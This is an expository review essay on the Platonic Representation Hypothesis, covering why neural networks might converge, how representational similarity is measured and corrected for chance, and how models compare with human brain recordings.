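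In the discussion of Wentworth's post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, one commenter accepted that some abstractions are useful, but not the stronger claim that they are unique. Another gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by picturing a third island, sometimes an entirely imaginary one, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. So people with the same kind of brain, crossing the same sort of sea, had formed different concepts.

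Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have an intuitive notion of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. If so, an AI system would either have our concept of a tree or lack it. That would help communication, but we still wouldn't know how many of our concepts the system would have, or how many of its concepts we would lack. A third commenter expected the hypothesis to hold better for trees than for justice, which depends on human social instincts and the accidents of evolution.

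### Three pressures on neural networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are developing representations that converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. In the paper's analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the world that produced them is outside the cave. The paper proposes three pressures that drive the convergence.

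The first argument is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations. A network that only has to distinguish living things from objects can encode a dog, a wolf and an oak identically. If it also has to identify which things move, it must encode the oak differently, and if it has to identify which make good pets, it must encode the dog and the wolf differently. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and predicting text amounts to a great many tasks at once. Huh and colleagues limit the argument to general systems, because a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts.

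Extra tasks stop a network from discarding information, but they don't determine how it arranges the information it keeps. Rescaling units can still change the distances between the representations of different inputs without changing the output. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this freedom in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. The paper proves that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting weights determine how far the representation is stretched, so two runs almost surely produce different distances, however much data they have. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the distances match. These theorems cover a very simple model, and several of their predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on networks outside the theorems' assumptions.

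The second pressure is capacity. Suppose different training objectives share roughly the same best representation. Small networks can't reach it, so each learns a different approximation, while larger networks come closer to it and so to each other. The argument depends on this assumption, because if many representations are equally good, a larger network has more room to differ, as Theiss and colleagues found with spare units.

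The third pressure Huh and colleagues propose is simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but they argue that training favours simple fits, and more strongly in larger networks. This bias may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, or from the training process itself. Much of their argument depends on it, because the other two pressures still allow many solutions.

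A theorem about deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear activation function, gives some support to the idea that training selects a shared solution. The theorem appears in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains the proof. If two such networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample of the data, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most of the equally good solutions do not match in this way, so the convergence comes from the training method and would not follow from the data or capacity alone.

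Ziyin and Chuang add that the proof suggests at least six ways to break the match. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) cites a theoretical prediction that weight decay can weaken or destroy this kind of similarity, but in Shi and colleagues' autoencoder, weight decay produced it. Evidently, a general preference for simple solutions is not enough to predict whether two networks will converge, because convergence also depends on the details of training.

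### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues also derive the representation that one family of networks, contrastive learners, would share. These networks are trained to distinguish pairs of things that occurred together from pairs put together at random. In a world with only four kinds of event, someone walking along a desert coast sees surf, a shell, a camel or a dune. The table shows how often each pair occurs at neighbouring moments, out of every 32 pairs.

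| | Surf | Shell | Camel | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surf | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shell | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Camel | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Dune | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each event fills a quarter of all moments, so if neighbouring moments were unrelated, every cell would be 32 × ¼ × ¼ = 2. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares the actual frequency with this chance level:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

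Surf next to surf occurs twice as often as chance, which gives a PMI of 1. Surf next to a shell occurs exactly as often as chance, which gives 0, and surf next to a dune half as often, which gives −1. A contrastive learner arrives at these values as follows:

1. It receives real pairs, taken from neighbouring moments, and random pairs, taken from unrelated moments. Suppose it gets two real pairs for every random one. It has to classify each pair as real or random.
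2. Surf–surf makes up 4/32 of the real pairs and 2/32 of the random ones. Because there are twice as many real pairs, the odds that a surf–surf pair is real are 2 × 4/2, or 4 to 1. For surf–shell they are 2 to 1, and for surf–dune they are even.
3. The learner's error is smallest when its score for each pair equals the logarithm of these odds. The logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so the score is PMI + 1. The three scores are 2, 1 and 0.
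4. The learner has to compute each score from its representations of the two events, by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Training therefore pushes it towards representations whose similarities are 2, 1 and 0.

One set of representations that works is surf (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), shell (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), camel (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and dune (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Surf and shell share a single 1, so their similarity is 1. Rotating all four together changes the individual numbers but none of the similarities, so two learners can represent the same relations between events without having any units in common.

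Now suppose a second learner gets no pictures, only a diary with one word for each moment. The words follow the same table as the events, so the odds are the same and so are the similarities. With f for the first learner's representation, g for the second's and · for the multiplying and adding in step 4:

f(a) · f(b) − c₁ = PMI(a, b) = g(a) · g(b) − c₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the mix of real and random pairs, and they affect whether any representations can fit the target scores exactly. With equal numbers of each, the target scores would have been 1, 0 and −1, which no representations fit exactly. The sixteen scores would add up to −4, but their sum has to equal the squared length of the four representations added together, which can't be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that some constant allows an exact fit if the world is smooth enough. They call this condition "somewhat strict"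 and think convergence doesn't need an exact fit.

They also tested the idea on real data. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs, estimated how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other, and laid the colours out in space according to PMI. They then made similar layouts from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. After rotation and rescaling, all the layouts roughly matched a standard map of how different any two colours look to people.

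### What fails without the assumptions

The derivation assumes a world of discrete events in which every sensor gives each event its own distinct record, without loss or noise. Suppose a microphone on the same coast picks up the surf and the camel, but a shell and a dune are both silent. The audio learner must treat the shell and the dune as a single event, silence. Surf then occurs next to silence 3 times in 32, against 4 expected by chance, and so does the camel, so silence is equally similar to both. The learner with pictures puts the shell nearer the surf and the dune nearer the camel, and no amount of extra audio would lead the audio learner to that arrangement. Random noise in a sensor also changes the table, by mixing up distinct events.

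Huh and colleagues accept this limit, since a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a sentence can't convey everything about watching an eclipse. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the amount of information two inputs share caps how similar their representations can become. Consistent with this, longer captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

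The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues proved that two learners trained with different contrastive objectives in an idealised world of this kind rank distances in the same order but give them different values. At one setting, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first learner become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. Any item would have the same nearest neighbour in both learners, but the other items would be further away by different amounts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports something similar for real networks, where agreement about which items are neighbours held up better than agreement about distances. Most language models are trained to predict the next token rather than with a contrastive objective. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training also picks up co-occurrence, but their derivation doesn't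 cover it.

### Relations in the data and reality itself

The derivation doesn't require the surf or the camel to exist. If the 32 pairs came from an animated film about dragons, the learners would converge in the same way. Ramidi and Scharp make this objection with real models. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours in each language, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. The structure is therefore shared even though there are no dragons for it to represent.

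*Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging and objects only to the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the mathematics compares relations between inputs, and that the learners converge on a co-occurrence statistic of their data. For pictures and text, that statistic reflects how people currently use words and images, and it can change as their practices change. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain pattern of activity, but a horse in poor light causes it too. Something has to make the pattern stand for "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks might share both the pattern and the mistake, so their similarity can't settle which of these the pattern stands for. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained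 on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Huh and colleagues partly anticipated this. They present their derivation as only one candidate for what networks converge on, and say that an "event" can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the endpoint is.

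The dispute affects what to expect from future systems. If networks are converging on the structure of the world, a system trained on radio telescope data or on its own experiments should develop much the same representations as one trained on the internet. If they are converging on the statistics of human pictures and text, their representations could diverge as soon as their training data does. The critics are right that the mathematics doesn't favour the first possibility. But even if the second is correct, those statistics aren't arbitrary, because people tend to write about mountains and trails together when they have encountered them together.

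Ramidi and Scharp also discuss the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. "Grue" sounds more complicated than "green", but if "grue" and its opposite "bleen" are the basic words, "green" is the one that needs a date in its definition. Ramidi and Scharp use the example to question whether our categories are fundamental. It also raises a problem for the appeal to simplicity, because what counts as simple depends on the basic parts one starts with. Artificial networks have similar parts, so the same things may be simple for all of them, but different things may be simple for a brain, which has different parts.

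### From agreement among machines to agreement with people

Even if AI systems converge with one another, they could converge on something unlike any human mind. Huh and colleagues expect brains to be subject to the same pressures as AI systems, because both have to extract structure from images, sounds and text. This is plausible for the pressure that comes from performing many tasks, but less clear for the pressure toward simplicity, where the evidence is about how training affects artificial networks. The case for convergence on humans is much stronger with two further premises, neither of which is about capability itself.

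One reason AI models may come to resemble human minds is that their training data come from people. A model that predicts text does better if it groups things as the writers did, and a model that learns from captioned pictures has to pick out the things an English speaker would mention. Ramidi and Scharp point out that even data without words have a human slant. Ordinary photographs record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, usually from human eye level, and compression discards details that people tend not to notice. The photographs in the colour experiment, for example, came from cameras built for human vision. Cameras sensitive to ultraviolet, as bees' eyes are, would have produced a different table of co-occurrences.

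Training on human data is probably the strongest reason to expect today's models to resemble people, and it is close to Pope's argument that data shape a mind more than architecture does. But text records what people concluded and how they explained it, and mostly leaves out how their brains reached the conclusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned the schoolbook explanation of carrying the 1 but did the sum another way. Human data should therefore make a model's answers and categories more human-like than its algorithms, and this effect weakens wherever developers train on something else.

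The other premise is that researchers prefer human-like systems. Huh and colleagues list this among the limitations of their hypothesis. AI researchers often aim, openly or not, to imitate human reasoning and performance, so they may keep human-like designs and drop others, even if different kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also mention the "hardware lottery", the tendency of methods to succeed because they suit the available chips. That would make AI systems resemble each other without making them more like brains.

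The researchers' preference makes human-like AI more likely for as long as that preference lasts. It also weakens the evidence for the rest of the argument, because similarities among models that people selected for similar qualities may reflect that selection rather than what capability requires. Ramidi and Scharp propose using simulated worlds whose underlying factors are known in advance. Researchers could generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from such a world, train a separate model on each type of data, and check whether the models recover the same factors. This would remove much of the human influence from the data, though people would still choose the world and design the networks.

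## How similarity is measured, and whether networks are converging

If the arguments for convergence are right, networks should represent the same inputs more similarly as they become more capable. Testing this requires a measure of how similar two representations are. Researchers use several, and whether networks appear to converge can depend on which one they choose.

### Kernels and two ways to compare them

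Researchers can't compare two networks' raw numbers directly, because their units don't correspond and may differ in number. They compare tables of similarities instead. A *kernel* is a function that takes two inputs and returns how similar a network's representations of them are. Huh and colleagues use one that multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, as the contrastive learner did with the surf and the shell:

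K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of item i. For n items, the kernel gives an n-by-n table. A second network gives another table of the same size, L, even if the two networks have different numbers of units. The networks can also take different kinds of input. For example, item i can be a photograph for a vision model and the photograph's caption for a language model.

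*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole of one table with the whole of the other. The first step is to subtract each network's average representation from all its representations, which gives the centred tables K̄ and L̄. Then:

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of items. The numerator is large when pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other, and the denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by the same number doesn't change the score.

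The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* uses only the closest items. For each item i, it takes the k nearest neighbours in the first network, Aₖ(i), and in the second, Bₖ(i), and counts how many appear in both lists:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Suppose a vision model and a language model each encode five items as a single number. The vision model gives dog 1, wolf 2, horse 4, cup 9 and teapot 10. The language model gives wolf 1, horse 3, dog 4, cup 9 and teapot 10. The dog is nearest the wolf in the vision model, perhaps because they look alike, and nearest the horse in the language model, perhaps because people keep both. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows, nearest first:

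| Item | Vision model | Language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, horse | horse, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, horse | horse, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Cup | teapot, horse | teapot, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Teapot | cup, horse | cup, dog | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8. With k = 1, the score falls to 0.4, because only the cup and the teapot have the same nearest neighbour in both models. Neighbours picked at random would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 1. The CKA is 0.84, mostly because the animals are far from the crockery in both models.

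So both models group the animals together, but every animal's closest neighbour differs between the two models. The score reflects the shared grouping when k is larger and the different closest neighbours when k = 1.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models that take the same kind of input. They then chose the neighbour score, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This reason is sensible, but they chose the score after seeing the weak CKA result.

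Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset, using k = 10. The models ranged from large transformers to small networks trained on artificial images, and one had random weights. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could do nearly as well as the best model. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues adapted Tolstoy's line about happy families to say that strong models are all alike, while each weak model is weak in its own way. But the models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't show that competence made them alike.

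In the better-known test, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They compared every layer of each language model with every layer of each vision model and kept the highest similarity score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting web text had representations more similar to those of vision models. They also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. For these results, Huh and colleagues averaged a language model's activity over the whole caption. When they used its activity at the last token instead, they found no strong similarity to the vision models unless they first put the caption into a prompt about the image. With the prompt, the trends were similar and the scores slightly lower.

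The similarity rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of 1. With k = 10, this means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. A score of 0.16 is far above the chance level of about 0.01 (10/1,023), but the models still disagreed about most neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

### Why wider and deeper networks score higher

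In 2026, Gröger and colleagues pointed out two ways a bigger model can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to the model it is compared with. One is by having wider layers, meaning more units in each.

Suppose two unrelated networks, X and Y, each have a layer d units wide. Each unit's output is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of all the others. Since the networks have nothing in common, their similarity score should be close to zero. CKA can also be written as a fraction using covariances, which measure how far two units rise and fall together over the n items. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between X's units and Y's units. The denominator is the square root of the product of two such sums, one for X's units with each other and one for Y's.

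1. With unlimited data, the covariance between a unit in X and a unit in Y would be zero. With n items it misses zero by luck, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² such pairs, so the top averages d²/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove.
2. Within X, different units are also unrelated. There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs of them, which contribute d(d − 1)/(n − 1).
3. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, whose square averages 1 + 2/(n − 1). The d units therefore contribute d + 2d/(n − 1).
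4. Steps 2 and 3 add up to d(n + d)/(n − 1). The sum for Y is the same, so the bottom of the fraction is also about d(n + d)/(n − 1).
5. Dividing the top by the bottom gives:

CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

When a layer has as many units as there are items, two networks with nothing in common score about 0.5. With 1,024 items and layers of 8,192 units, they score about 0.89. Lowering the chance score to 0.01 would require 99 items for every unit. In the comparison of language and vision models, some language models had eight times as many units per layer as there were items.

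This happens because random points in a very wide space are all about equally far apart, so each item resembles only itself. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else, so they match regardless of what the networks have learned. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

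*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* questions whether reasoning about random numbers applies to trained networks, whose representations are highly structured. It suggests instead that wide models score higher because they have more room to keep different attributes apart, which makes them actually more alike. Some of the effect could be real for this reason. But Gröger and colleagues also tested vision models that were trained the same way and differed only in size, using the same 1,024 pictures, and found that the score these models could reach by chance rose with their width.

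The other problem is depth. Comparing two 12-layer models involves 144 pairs of layers, while comparing a 24-layer model with an 80-layer one involves 1,920. Even if none of the layers are related, the highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected gap between the highest score and the average grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In this example, that limit rises by about a quarter. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent. But large models tend to be both wide and deep, so the two effects add up.

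### Correcting for chance by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level directly instead of calculating it from a formula. For a language model and a vision model, the correction works like this:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and repeat the whole computation. Every layer must get the same shuffle, and the search for the best pair must be repeated too, since the search is one source of the inflation.
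3. Do this 200 times. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold, τ. Unrelated representations would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The method does not require a bell-curve distribution, because it computes the shuffled scores from the networks' own representations.

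Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the set-up of Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability before and after.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without each item's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

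All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score. The tendency of CKA to rise with ability mostly disappeared, though a moderate correlation remained for linear CKA. Results were similar for videos and their descriptions. The neighbour score rose with model size, provided the video model was large enough, but the corrected CKA did not.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement of items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The correction barely changes Huh and colleagues' result, because they based their main claim on the neighbour score. It does more to weaken studies that inferred convergence from uncorrected CKA.

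### From a thousand items to fifteen million

An item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 make up about 1% of the collection, so they are not necessarily very near. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement lasts when closer neighbours are available. They kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with OpenLLaMA, a language model.

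| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. At 15 million items, this means counting the nearest 150,000 as neighbours.

They explain the difference with a photograph of a car. A small collection may contain only one other car, and both models pick it because nothing else is as similar. With millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so the two make different but reasonable choices. The agreement on 1,024 items therefore shows that both models group cars together, much as the two models in the five-item example agreed on which items were animals. In this view, what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about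 broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether any two models would agree less when there are more items to choose from, using pairs of models that take the same kind of input. As the collection grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA continued to agree on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 35% and 45% of the time. Agreement between language and vision models still fell when the researchers chose the best layers afresh for each collection, used other models, or replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

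The trend with capability also looks weaker than it did in 2024. In a collection of a million items with k = 10, stronger language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones, although the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including newer ones that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest in the original study, on at least one benchmark. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. When it was measured by tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. The vision model may be limiting the score. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not improve the language and vision models together.

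To see what language and vision models share, they used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and had Google's Gemini describe each picture. They compared the models using CKA and a rank correlation, which measures how closely two models agree when all the pairs of items are ordered from closest to furthest apart. Agreement between language and vision models was 83–92% as high as agreement between different vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% as high on the rank correlation.

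CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which the representations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions, the rank correlation between a vision model and a language model was 0.75. Adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. Those other directions contain more than noise, because they were largely similar between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models. Language models from different families ordered the pictures within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Networks that learn from the same kind of data are thus already very similar by this measure, but it is uncertain whether networks that learn from different kinds of data will become so.

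### What can be said for the hypothesis

A score of 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times what chance would produce, since picking ten neighbours at random from 15 million items would give about 0.0000007. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which does not fit the score and collection size they report. The comparison with chance overstates how well the models agree, though, because most of the matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicates that a filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Koepke and colleagues add that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so 1% overlap, though far above chance, shows only partial agreement.

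A defender can also blame the captions, since a language model can't group cars by pose if the caption doesn't mention the pose. Longer descriptions did raise the corrected CKA on the original 1,024 pictures, from 0.66 to 0.82. But the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with the score still well below the level of agreement among language models. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. This is plausible but not certain, because even 500 words leave out a great deal of a photograph.

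Their results also show more detailed agreement than their conclusion suggests. When they compared pictures only with others in the same category, the agreement between language and vision models was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models. Models that shared only broad categories would not have agreed about the order of pictures within a category.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* explains how networks could share the same attributes and still get low similarity scores. It treats each item as a short list of attributes, which a network represents by adding up one direction per attribute. A dog, for example, is an animal, furry and tame. It shares "animal" and "furry" with a wolf, "animal" and "tame" with a horse, and nothing with a cup. Any network that has these attributes will put the dog near the wolf and the horse and far from the cup. But a network that gives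 more weight to fur will put the dog closer to the wolf, while one that gives more weight to tameness will put it closer to the horse. The two networks have roughly the same neighbourhoods but different distances.

Some experiments support this account. Features extracted by sparse autoencoders often matched better between vision and language models than the models' original activity did. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling also raised the similarity. Language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into representations for search and comparison) agreed more about common words than about rare ones, roughly as one would expect if the models represented rare words with more random error. More data might therefore remove some of the mismatch.

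On this account, however, the weights depend on what a network was trained to do. More data would not remove these differences in weights, so networks should share a set of attributes but not a single representation. This seems to fit the results better than either full convergence or agreement about broad categories alone. It would also help anyone who wants to translate between networks, because adjusting weights is easier than supplying missing attributes.

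### Similar representations and different computations

Even a perfect score would show only that two networks represent their inputs the same way at the layers compared. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, argue that networks can share representations and still differ in what they can do with them. They cite a result in which the CKA between language models was 0.875 before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards.

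The result comes from *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They repeated part of the study with two larger models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer at which the probe beat chance as the point of decision, and computed CKA separately for the layers before and after it. They conclude that the models take in a problem similarly but work on it differently.

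The figures are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used CKA without subtracting a chance level, and some of their comparisons involved only about 200 problems. For random layers 3,000 units wide, the formula above gives a chance level of 0.94 with 200 problems. Trained layers are far from random, so their chance level is probably lower, but nobody can tell how much of the 0.875 it accounts for. Untrained models were also more similar to each other than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so a high score need not reflect anything the models learned.

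Width can't easily explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, since the models were the same before and after. But the later layers also prepare each model's output in its own token vocabulary, so they might differ even if the models reasoned in the same way. In a separate check, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The drop is suggestive, but the comparison needs to be repeated with corrected scores.

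Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model would be right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Erasing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang infer that the shared information plays almost no part in producing answers. But the probe detects whether an answer will be right, and a model could solve a problem without using that information, just as a student can do a sum without considering how confident they are. The test therefore provides little evidence about the information that models do use to solve the problem.

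The small networks that Theiss and colleagues studied give firmer support for the general point that a high similarity score does not guarantee the same computation. In those networks, where the mathematics is exact, different functions could have closely matching patterns of similarity.

Usama and Chang found that models were more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. The CKA was 0.897 for the first group and 0.830 for the second, and the neighbour score, which width does not inflate, was 0.645 and 0.584. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models became alike by getting things right. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which leaves less room for differences between them.

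Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, so the models were more alike where they succeeded. Usama and Chang explain this by arguing that arithmetic has few correct methods, whereas questions about science or common sense can be answered in many ways. This is close to Minsky's argument from sparseness, in which minds come to agree where good solutions are rare. Usama and Chang thought of the explanation only after seeing the result, but others can test it. If it is right, then in formal logic, too, models should be most alike on the problems they solve.

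## Whether more capable models resemble human brains and behaviour more

Researchers test whether neural networks are converging with people as well as with each other by comparing models with recordings of brain activity, the time people take to read each word, and the choices people make in experiments.

### How an encoding model works

An *encoding model* is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts brain activity from a network's representation of the same input. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies of language models, and 22 of them used this method. With pictures, it works like this:

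1. A person looks at several thousand photographs in a scanner. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of the brain called voxels. The network gets the same photographs, and researchers record the activity of one of its layers.
2. For each voxel, the researchers fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b. If xᵢ is the layer's activity for photograph i, the predicted response is w · xᵢ + b. With yᵢ for the voxel's actual response, they choose the weights that minimise

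 Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Researchers choose the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a layer with more units than there are photographs could fit every response perfectly, including the noise, and then predict new responses badly. They choose the size of the penalty, α, and the best layer using only the photographs set aside for fitting. They then predict the responses to new photographs and compute the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

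Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel responds differently each time the same photograph appears. The score it would get is called the *noise ceiling*. Suppose the part of the response that depends on the photograph has a variance of 1 and the random part has a variance of 3. The ceiling is then √(1/(1 + 3)) = 0.5. If researchers show each photograph 12 times and average the responses, the random variance falls to 3/12 = 0.25 and the ceiling rises to √(1/1.25), or about 0.89. Studies usually divide the raw score by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

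Ceilings vary greatly between recording methods. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) used eight datasets, whose average ceilings ranged from 0.98 for recordings from electrodes in monkeys' brains to 0.30 for one set of EEG recordings, made with electrodes on the scalp. A low raw score can therefore result from a noisy recording rather than a poor model.

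### Why good prediction does not prove a shared mechanism

The fitted weights can combine a network's units in whatever way best predicts the brain's responses. Suppose a patch of cortex responds to faces, and a network has no unit for faces but has one for skin tones and one for round shapes. In ordinary photographs, skin tones and round shapes mostly occur together when there is a face, so a weighted sum of the two units predicts the patch's response well. The prediction would fail for a face painted green, but the test photographs may not include one.

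The score also depends on how much data the researchers have for fitting the weights. This affected the score more than anything else Gokce and colleagues varied, including the size and training of the network. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. This standard is lower than it sounds because the other person's scan is also noisy, and averaging nine people's scans gave substantially better predictions than using one. Models with very different designs and training also got nearly the same scores, so the scores could not be used to tell which of them worked more like a brain.

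Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. The visual cortex consists of many areas, starting with one called V1, and each area in one person's brain resembles the various areas of another person's brain to different degrees. This pattern of resemblance, the area's profile, is much the same from person to person. A model of V1 should have the same profile as V1, matching V1 well and the later areas less well. None of the models reproduced the profiles as closely as another human brain did. Meta's V-JEPA 2 models had the highest overall scores on the ordinary test, which measures how well a model predicts brain activity, but they did badly on the stricter test for most areas.

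### Vision models and visual cortex

In the early 2010s, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted this activity better, which suggested that progress in AI would automatically produce better models of the brain.

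Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. They found that, past a certain level of accuracy on ImageNet, the more accurate a network was, the worse it predicted the neurons' responses. For example, a network with 84.9% accuracy did no better than one with 74.3%. Each monkey had seen only 14 images, but in many positions, so the recordings showed which parts of each image the neurons responded to. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

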